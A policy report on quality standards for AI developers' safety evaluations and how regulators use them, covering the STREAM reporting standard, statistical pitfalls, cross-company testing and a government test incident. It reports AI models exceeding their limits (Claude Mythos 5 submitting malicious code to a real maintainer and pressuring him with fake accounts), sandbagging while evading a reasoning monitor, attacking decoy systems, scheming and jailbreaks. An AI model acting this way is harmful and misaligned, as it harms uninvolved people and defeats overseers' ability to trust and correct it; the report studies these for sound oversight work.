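# Quality standards for AI developers' own safety research, and why regulators need them

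## What developers' own safety research is and how regulators use it

Companies that build large AI models run their own tests for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour in those models. Regulators in the European Union and the United States use the results, although no shared rule defines a good test and each company largely decides how to run its studies, what to publish and how to interpret the results.

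Developer safety research means a company's studies of its own models' dangerous abilities, behaviour and safeguards. Most of it is evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that companies and governments partly base highly consequential release decisions on such tests. Self-assessment is when a company itself judges whether its model or its conduct meets a requirement. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with aviation and medicine, where Boeing does not decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly and drug companies do not have the final say on their own trials.

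### The main kinds of study

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, or cause it unaided. For example, a test might check whether the model can troubleshoot a virology experiment, or find and exploit an unknown flaw in a web browser. Testers usually want to measure the model's underlying ability, so they may switch off the filters around it or use a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse.

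Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI planted decoy targets around very hard hacking exercises to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests and that Astra never did.

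A behaviour test can also cast doubt on the capability tests. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers told the model to do badly on purpose in a quiz on dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed in secret. This makes a low score weaker evidence of safety, although nothing in the experiment suggests that Astra underperforms on purpose without being told to.

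Tests of safeguards measure the protections around the ability: trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. Testers try to get past them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. The research organisation FAR.AI argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should publish results both with and without safeguards, and that most publish only one of the two. Results without safeguards indicate what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards or stealing the model, but not how hard the safeguards are to get past.

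Companies plan and report these studies in three kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does about the results. Twelve companies had one by the time METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model report, also called a system card or model card, comes out with a model and describes its safety tests. In a risk report, which is broader, a company uses all its evidence to argue how much risk its models pose. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, the company's risk reports cover its full range of models, while each system card covers one new model.

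### One result, from test to regulator

One of the tests in the Astra system card has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed them for SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory situation and offers four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio had given the test to 36 virology experts, whose mean score was 22.1%. A comparison score like this, from people or earlier models, is called a baseline.

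OpenAI then needed a threshold, the level of ability or risk at which a company says it will add safeguards or stop. An expert at the 78th percentile had scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded this to 31%, took it as an estimate of the 80th percentile, and used it as an "indicative threshold". Astra scored 55.78%. Because the model refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculated a cautious upper figure of 63.11% by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

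This was one of four tests for the rating "High", which OpenAI gives to models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Astra passed the threshold on three of them, but one of those three results depended on how refusals were scored. That test was a quiz about hands-on laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80%, and Astra scored 63.33%, or 90% with refusals counted as successes. OpenAI took the cautious approach of counting them as successes and treated Astra as High, adding that further laboratory studies with people might change that conclusion.

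The rating required safeguards, which OpenAI staff described in an internal report. The company withheld part of that report from the public version. Based on the report, OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

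Results of this kind change what companies do. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the company's top rating, for hacking. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections. Companies can also release a model with different safeguards for different users. In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use, with blocks on high-risk biology and hacking tasks, and Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, without the relevant blocks.

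How a developer's safety research reaches a regulator depends on the jurisdiction. A company that has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send a model report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, before putting the model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). According to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to request information, obtain access to models and have them recalled.

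SB 53 is a California law on the most capable AI models. Before deploying one, a developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that a system card containing this information satisfies the requirement. Developers send summaries confidentially to the state's emergency office only for models in internal use, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. State officials may therefore start with the same information as the public when they review a released model.

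### What a quality standard could govern

People who call for "standards" in this field may mean different kinds of rules. A conduct standard sets how a study must be carried out. For the virology test, it might fix which version of the model to use, how many attempts to allow and how to count refusals. A reporting standard, such as STREAM for chemical and biological tests, sets what the write-up must disclose. OpenAI's account of the virology test does fairly well on disclosure, since it gives the number of questions, the expert scores, the scoring rule and the origin of the 31%. A reader told only that Astra "exceeded the threshold" could not have noticed how much the treatment of refusals matters in the quiz on laboratory knowledge.

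Neither rule determines what anyone may conclude, because that depends on the test's validity. A test has internal validity if it measures what its makers claim, and external validity if the result holds outside the test. A test that involves picking the true statements about a failed experiment may well be a fair measure of troubleshooting knowledge. But it does not establish whether a novice with that help could grow a virus, and improving the write-up would not change that.

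Astra's hacking rating shows how much this leaves to a developer's judgment. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it meets either of two conditions, one of which is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The company's experts had Astra attack one browser and one operating system, and it broke into both. It first broke into a build of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. Irregular, an outside security firm, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI was cautious and rated the model Critical, but a company that read "many" more literally might have defended a lower rating with the same evidence, and no standard would have ruled that out.

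Study quality is also distinct from compliance with a company's own policy. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that it rated High for hacking. The Midas Project, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, accused the company of releasing it without safeguards that OpenAI's safety framework required for that rating. OpenAI cited the framework's wording in its defense. The dispute was over what OpenAI had to do after testing the model, and the test itself could have been excellent whichever side was right.

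METR found that only seven of the twelve frameworks commit to drawing out a model's full abilities in testing, so some companies could run weak tests and still keep every promise they had made. Legal compliance is separate from both test quality and keeping promises. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, states that it is not designed to address every legal obligation, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law behind it.

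### Why quality varies

Part of the trouble is that measurement in this field is immature. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body, acknowledges that there is little scientific consensus and that small changes in a prompt's wording can change a score substantially. Models have also begun to cheat on tests and to recognise when they are being tested, as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told reporters for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Two competent teams acting in good faith can therefore reach different answers.

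Teams can also put different amounts of work into elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test through prompts, tools, further training or repeated attempts. One team may spend weeks building tools for the model while another types in each question once, and both can report that they ran the test. Weak elicitation lowers the score, which makes the model look safer than it is in a test for dangerous abilities. For this reason, OpenAI described its results for Astra as a lower bound on what the model can do.

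A missing baseline causes a similar problem, because 55.78% means very little without knowing that experts average 22.1%. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to consider marginal risk, meaning what the model adds beyond tools such as web search. The result depends on the baseline chosen, since a model may add a great deal compared with a search engine but almost nothing compared with last year's models.

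Companies set their own thresholds, which differ. In the versions that METR compared, OpenAI's High level for biology concerned meaningful help to novices relative to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent concerned extra expected harm "at severe scale" from actors with low to medium resources, relative to a world without generative AI. The same evidence could therefore put a model over one company's threshold but not the other's. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also found that company frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority.

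Time and money can also affect results, even when everyone is honest. Testers often have little time between a model's completion and its release. Bengio and colleagues noted that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. A team with a reassuring score and a launch next week has little reason to try another set of prompts, but it will recheck an alarming score.

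In most sciences, other laboratories would catch some of this by repeating the work. They mostly cannot repeat AI developers' safety research, because the best models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and companies have internal models more capable than any they offer the public. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published accounts also rarely give the precise conditions of a test or enough detail to establish whether a company softened or withheld bad findings.

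### Justified secrecy and outside review

Some of this secrecy is justified. A full account of how a model helped with a pathogen, or how a jailbreak got past the filters, would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into because their makers might not yet have fixed the flaws. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory, and a developer who knows the details of a test can game it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing some of the questions and hiding the rest, which helps with leaked questions but much less with dangerous content. Outsiders who see a gap in a report still cannot tell whether the company left it for safety or for convenience.

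Someone other than the developer therefore has to see the hidden material. Assurance is evidence from such a party that others can rely on a safety claim. One way to produce it is an audit, in which an independent party with access to non-public information examines a company's claims and practices against stated criteria.

Much of the outside work today falls short of that, because the company chooses the reviewer and agrees the terms. SecureBio and Irregular both tested Astra before release, and their results appear in OpenAI's own system card. Such reviews are valuable, and the card includes Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets even though it fits poorly with the Critical rating. But Brundage and colleagues observed that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. According to the Future of Life Institute's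 *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), one route to publishing GPT-5 results without OpenAI's approval opened only after release, and only for tests that evaluators ran independently on the deployed model.

A reviewer is independent to the extent that the company cannot steer the result. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies cannot choose one likely to favor them, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They would also let auditors choose their own measures. An independent reviewer can still lack access or time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined whether people could monitor Astra's reasoning, but it had limited testing time and did not complete its tests of the model working as an agent. It made no claim about how well monitoring would work overall.

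## Chemical and biological risk tests compared with a reporting standard

Most people who want to judge a company's safety test have only the company's own write-up. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed the STREAM reporting standard for chemical and biological tests because model reports often left out basic facts about how companies ran their tests and how the results affected decisions.

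The eight authors included researchers from METR, SecureBio, Stanford University and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and they took advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. METR and SecureBio both test models, so some of the authors were writing rules for their own kind of work.

The first version of the standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The virology test that OpenAI gave to Astra is one example. McCaslin and colleagues do not consider this version sufficient for red-teaming, in which experts probe a model freely, or for human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help.

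### What a report must contain

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which attacker and which danger the test concerns, and what scores would count as evidence for or against that danger |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Whether there are enough questions, who wrote the answer key, and whether graders agreed with each other |
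| Model elicitation | 3 | Whether the company tested the version it released, which safeguards were on, and how hard it tried to draw out the model's ability |
| Model performance | 3 | How uncertain the score is and how much it changes under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who or what the company compared the model with, and whether the comparison was fair |
| Results interpretation | 5 | How the company got from scores to a decision, and what results would have changed that decision |

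Some criteria are alternatives. For example, three apply only when people grade open-ended answers and another three only when an AI model does.

Each criterion has a minimum and usually some further requirements. For an expert baseline, the report must at least state the number of experts and their qualifications, and full credit also requires an account of how the company recruited them. A grader gives 1 point if the report meets the minimum and all or most of the further requirements, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and no points otherwise. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a company gets no credit for expert scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

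A few criteria go beyond what scientific papers normally include. A company must state how long its staff had to consider the results before release, because in some past releases they had only hours or days. It must also disclose notable disagreements about what the results meant, and predict how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. A score just below a threshold is much less reassuring if better prompts and tools will probably push the model over it within that time.

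### Three model reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have been following it. The reports were among the most detailed of the time. Some other companies had published no report on their best model, or too little about these tests to compare.

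For most tests, two of the three researchers independently checked every criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle differences, by majority vote if necessary, and invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalising the grades. Only one person did the initial grading for Gemini, because of a lack of time. All the graders had helped to write STREAM, and even they found that applying it took some subjective judgment.

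Taken together, the companies did fairly well. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one company met the minimum on at least one test, and for eight of those 16, at least one test earned full credit. (The tally has 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently because it counts each set of alternative criteria once.) Individual tests did much worse. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best-documented test reached 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's reached 5 of 19.

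All three companies used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test that OpenAI later gave to Astra, but they reported their results differently. Google DeepMind published confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two published human scores but no confidence intervals. A reader needs both to tell whether a model does better than experts.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers and found that the new model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This is more worrying than a modest improvement on the previous Gemini. However, the virology comparison favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test.

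The o3 report shows how much a test result can depend on the format of the questions. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio later gave both models the version it recommends, in which they must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling. OpenAI had not ignored SecureBio's recommendation, which was published after the o3 report, but a reader of that report would have missed o3's improvement over o1.

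None of the three companies even partly satisfied any of the remaining seven criteria for any test. The most notable omissions were example questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have led the company to a different conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, reported a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions required factual recall or planning, which would help an attacker in very different ways.

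These grades are for reports from spring 2025, not for the ones companies publish now. Reed and colleagues warned that three reports from a few months might not be representative, and they had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. They encouraged OpenAI to publish the "indicative thresholds" it used internally, and the company later included them in its September 2026 report on Astra.

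### How missing details affect a conclusion

An invented example shows why these omissions matter. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that is at least as good as experts at fixing failed experiments. It reports that its new model answered 62 of 100 questions correctly and that experts averaged 58%.

The model's four-point lead over the experts could be due to chance. If the 100 questions are a random sample of those the test could have contained, the standard error of the model's 62% score is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors in each direction, runs from about 52% to 72%. The experts' 58% is well inside that range, so the model could be a little worse than the experts or much better. Even if the experts' average were exactly right, the test would need about 570 questions for a four-point lead to be statistically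 significant at the 5% level. With 33 questions, a score near 60% would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

(Luck matters much less when the gap is large. Astra scored more than twice the experts' average on the virology test, and no plausible sampling error would close that gap.)

Whether the invented model has crossed the threshold also depends on how the company treats uncertainty. It has crossed if the safeguards apply when any part of the interval is at or above 58%, but not if they apply only when the whole interval is above 58%. A company that chooses between these rules after seeing the score can choose the result it prefers, which is why full credit under STREAM requires it to disclose whether it set its thresholds before or after running the test.

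Suppose the report does not reveal who the experts were. If they were 40 virologists whose individual scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, their average is fairly precise, with a 95% interval from about 54% to 62%. With five such people, the interval is from about 43% to 73%, and the baseline is nearly useless. It is also possible that the 58% came from general biologists and that specialists would have scored 70%, in which case the model is probably still short of the level the company had in mind. Or perhaps the experts were rushed and badly paid, so the baseline is too low and the model looks more dangerous than it is.

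Weak elicitation would instead make the score too low. Suppose the company asked each question once and gave the model no tools, and a more determined team could have got 72 correct answers. The interval would then be about 63% to 81%, entirely above the experts' average. Such gains are realistic. McCaslin and colleagues cite 2023 research in which single techniques, such as training a model to use tools, raised scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models.

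A regulator who knows only the two percentages therefore cannot tell whether the model crossed the threshold, or even in which direction the published comparison is likely to be wrong.

### Reporting across the industry

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2026 covers nine companies, with evidence up to 3 June. The institute's staff compile each company's publications and survey answers under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then give letter grades in the areas they know, weighing the indicators as they see fit, and the institute averages the grades. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

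The five companies that passed had all published tests of the flagship models in the Index for chemical and biological risks, hacking, and deception or related misbehaviour. All except xAI had also tested whether a model could automate AI research. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had a separate set of tests for manipulating people. The institute found no published risk tests of these kinds for the other four companies' models. Z.ai did report a hacking score, but as a measure of performance.

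Readers of public documents can more easily tell that a company ran a test than how well it ran it. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with 12 experts with PhDs on one set of laboratory questions and reported the experts' 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. With only 12 experts, that figure depends on about two people's scores. Readers can spot this weakness only because OpenAI disclosed the sample size.

The choice of grading scheme also matters. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3.1 Pro referred readers to an earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro for details of its tests. The Future of Life Institute considered the earlier report when describing the company's elicitation. STREAM counts only the model report itself, so a STREAM grader would have had to ignore the earlier one.

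The institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor testing from poor transparency, because companies control what they disclose, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Mistral's F is therefore good evidence that the public knows very little about its tests, but weaker evidence of how good those tests are. The letter grades are also not very precise. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 appears as a C in the results table and as a C+ in the text.

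Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, took a broader and more mechanical approach. They combined public databases of test results into one record of about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks of all kinds, and checked which details accompanied each result. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The settings most often missing were the limit on the length of the model's answers and the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. Both can change a score. For example, a low limit can cut a model off before it finishes a long calculation.

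For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained an average of 16.6%. The databases may have missed some details that companies did publish, so these figures don't show that companies disclose nothing. But anyone relying on the public record will usually be unable to repeat the test.

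Repetition is rare in any case. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, 51.9% of comparisons showed a difference of more than 5%, the threshold at which Reuel and colleagues flag a discrepancy. Their flag ignores sampling error, however, and in the invented example above a five-point difference could easily be luck. They also found that outside reporting was more common for safety benchmarks than for most others, but this is less reassuring for chemical and biological risks, because outsiders cannot run a private test like Anthropic's 33 questions.

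A benchmark can also go out of date while companies still report it properly. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. Only one regularly updated his benchmark, and he gave each published set of questions an expiry date because he expected the questions to end up in new models' training data. The others had not updated theirs and had no plans to. They lacked the time, the money or any sign that people were using their work. Those who worked in industry did not use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations, relying instead on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback.

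The sample was very small, with five people recruited mostly through professional networks and social media, and they worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. The finding about industry probably does not apply to biology, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all used SecureBio's test. The worry about leaked questions probably applies there too, which is a reason to ask that model reports also state when the benchmark's makers last changed the questions and whether the model could have seen them.

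### Guidance on running a test

Like STREAM, Evaluation Cards cover only reporting, and they are designed to display existing information without requiring more. Reuel and colleagues argue that long checklists duplicate work and that developers have not widely adopted them. This is a reasonable concern about STREAM, which is voluntary and has 28 criteria. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the burden by providing a template, and many of their sample answers are only a few sentences long.

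Guidance on how to run the tests is more scattered. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on early best practices covers test design. The Forum's later report, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, supports using expert performance as a cut-off below which a company can rule out a risk. The UK AI Security Institute has published a protocol for elicitation experiments, and the research organisation RAND has made preliminary suggestions that cover a test from design to documentation. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued an initial public draft in 2026, *Practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models*, which Li and colleagues cite as a sign of growing institutional interest. All of this is advice, unlike the European Union's criteria for rigorous tests, which are part of a legal regime.

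The most demanding guidance concerns trials with people. In a randomised trial, researchers assign some participants at random to work with an AI model and others to work without it, and compare the results. This tests much more directly than a quiz whether a novice could do something dangerous with a model's help. Such trials are uncommon. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine companies ran one for the flagship model in its Index, although Anthropic had done so for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Panoplia Laboratories, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, also ran a trial to test whether models including Gemini 2.5 Pro helped novices with physical laboratory work more than the internet alone.

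*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines that cover both conduct and reporting. Researchers should keep the same version of the model throughout the trial, prevent the control group from using AI, and register their analysis plan in advance. The guidelines also distinguish four levels of openness. At the first level, researchers disclose which good practices they followed; at the second, they share their data and materials; at the third, an independent party verifies them; and at the fourth, others repeat the analysis or the whole trial. Researchers may make stronger claims at higher levels.

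One of the guidelines may be a poor fit for safety research. It advises researchers to claim a new effect only if results as strong as theirs would occur by chance less than 0.5% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. This reduces false alarms, but when the question is whether a model helps people make weapons, missing a real effect is usually the worse mistake, and a stricter threshold makes that more likely unless the trial is also larger. A company with a small trial could truthfully report that it found no significant effect, even if the model does help. The guidelines do call for adequate sample sizes and confidence intervals, and a regulator should probably look at the upper end of the interval before considering whether the result was significant. The guidelines also acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the framework in practice, and that AI models change too fast for traditional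 experiments to keep up.

### Dangerous details and badly designed tests

Fuller reporting could help attackers, particularly if it included sample answers or successful jailbreaks. McCaslin and colleagues accept this and allow companies to leave such details out of the public report. To get credit for them, a company must give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that party in its report. A regulator with the right expertise could play the same role. When a company publishes a sample question, it can black out the pathogen's name and the steps of the procedure while leaving enough to show how hard the question is.

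This seems a good solution, although it depends on the third party having the skill and time to examine what it receives. Other scientists also cannot check the hidden part. But most of what was missing in 2025 did not need such an arrangement. An attacker would probably not benefit from knowing how many experts took a test, how long they had, or how wide the confidence interval was.

A harder problem is that, as McCaslin and colleagues state, a report can meet their standard even if the tests in it are "highly flawed". A company could ask each question once, without tools, compare the model with three graduate students from a single laboratory, set the threshold after seeing the score, and give its safety team one afternoon to think about the result. If it disclosed and explained all of this, it could still get full marks. A regulator could see from the report that the test was worthless,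 but would need a rule about how to conduct tests to make the company run a better one.

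## The same models examined by two organisations

Regulators could more easily write a rule on how to run tests if they knew how much a result depends on who runs the test. Finding out requires two organisations to examine the same model, which rarely happens. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, and in 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Anthropic separately investigated the same harmful behaviour by one of Anthropic's models.

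### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal tests on the other's public models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests. OpenAI used the Claude models through a public interface and usually left their reasoning on.

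OpenAI's tests covered conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, false statements of fact, and scheming. In one test of conflicting instructions, a simulated user pushed the model to break a rule its operator had set. The Claude models did slightly better than o3, but human testers had found these conversations by probing OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI replayed them unchanged on Claude. A model usually does better against attacks designed around another model's weaknesses, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had expected the result for this reason.

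The scheming tests had a similar bias, because most of them had been built to catch OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had built 13 simulated tasks that tempted a model to break a rule and then lie about it, and OpenAI ran each task 100 times. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did worse. Overall, the two companies' models performed almost equally. If the bias gave Claude an advantage, a tie reflects slightly badly on Claude, but nobody knows how large the advantage was.

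OpenAI tested each model's resistance to jailbreaks with 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, and used an automatic grader to score the answers. The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. But when OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the apparent failures, they concluded that grading errors caused most of the gap. The grader often recorded a failure when a model had steered the user towards something harmless instead of bluntly refusing, and it made this mistake more often with Claude. A regulator who saw only the scores would have ranked the two companies largely on the basis of grading errors.

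Another jailbreak test asked models to act as maths tutors and never give away the answer. OpenAI's models can receive an extra layer of instructions from an app's developer, and with that layer o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. OpenAI left the layer out of its main comparison because Claude had no equivalent. This made the comparison fairer, but a worse guide to how OpenAI's models would perform in an app that used the layer.

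The largest differences were in how often models declined to answer. OpenAI asked factual questions without letting the models search the web, and the Claude models refused as many as 70% of them. On questions about real people, the Claude models refused almost ten times as often as o3 and o4-mini. The o3 model gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. On a separate set of short questions, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was about the same for o3 and both Claude models.

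The choice of measure matters a great deal here. Suppose a cautious model declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while a bolder model declines six and gets 47 right and 47 wrong. The bolder model gives about three times as many wrong answers and about three times as many correct ones, but both are right half the time when they answer. A company could honestly cite whichever of these figures suited it. OpenAI discussed both errors and refusals, and counted a refusal as better than a false answer, but it also argued that Claude's refusals limited its usefulness. Even the refusal rate depends on the mix of questions. Sonnet 4 declined 81% of questions about music and 33% of those about history. All the models did extremely well when they could search the web.

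Anthropic designed different tests to study how models behave in simulated high-stakes situations, often over long conversations, as VentureBeat reported. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an online summary of the results, o3 behaved better than Anthropic's own Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini behaved more worryingly than comparable Claude models, particularly in their willingness to help with misuse.

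The two companies therefore agreed that o3 was strong and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were weaker. o4-mini resisted most of OpenAI's jailbreaks but did poorly in Anthropic's misuse tests. Both results could be right, because a model that refuses a single disguised request may still comply during a long conversation. A buyer or regulator who read only one company's results would have formed a different impression of o4-mini from one who read only the other's.

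Both companies published some findings that favoured their rival, which makes those findings more credible. OpenAI said it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because each company had different access to the other's models and knew its own much better. It added that the scenarios were deliberately difficult and did not represent real-world behaviour. Anthropic also said its tests did not represent ordinary use, and that no single team could explore every useful way to design such tests, according to VentureBeat. All six models were already public when the testing began, so it could not have affected their release.

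### A harmful act during a government test

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing models' hacking ability with a challenge that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of the challenge's 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

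Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, then created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. The remaining run with such actions was one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, or 3%.

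UK AISI acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. In some versions of the challenge, the instructions had also mistakenly prohibited the intended solution, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In seven of the ten runs with these instructions, Mythos 5 tried the prohibited solution anyway. Both investigators therefore had a stake in the findings, since UK AISI had run a flawed test and Anthropic had made the model.

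When UK AISI first disclosed the incident, it did not know when Mythos 5 had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). During the attack, the model had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. UK AISI wanted to know whether that belief was reasonable, whether it had caused the attack, and how common such attacks were among other models. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) summarises the answers.

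*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full technical account. During a long task, a model's software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and corrected wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which indicated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In some trials they let the model continue, using a simulator to supply the outside world's responses. In others they asked it directly about the maintainer. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 per model.

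After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even when given all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A developer that only questioned this model about right and wrong would have badly misjudged how it would behave.

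The same gap appeared in six of the seven models in the main comparison, but its size depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the attack would harm a real person, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI often answered yes and attacked anyway. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap. A small change in wording could therefore make an industry-wide problem look like one company's.

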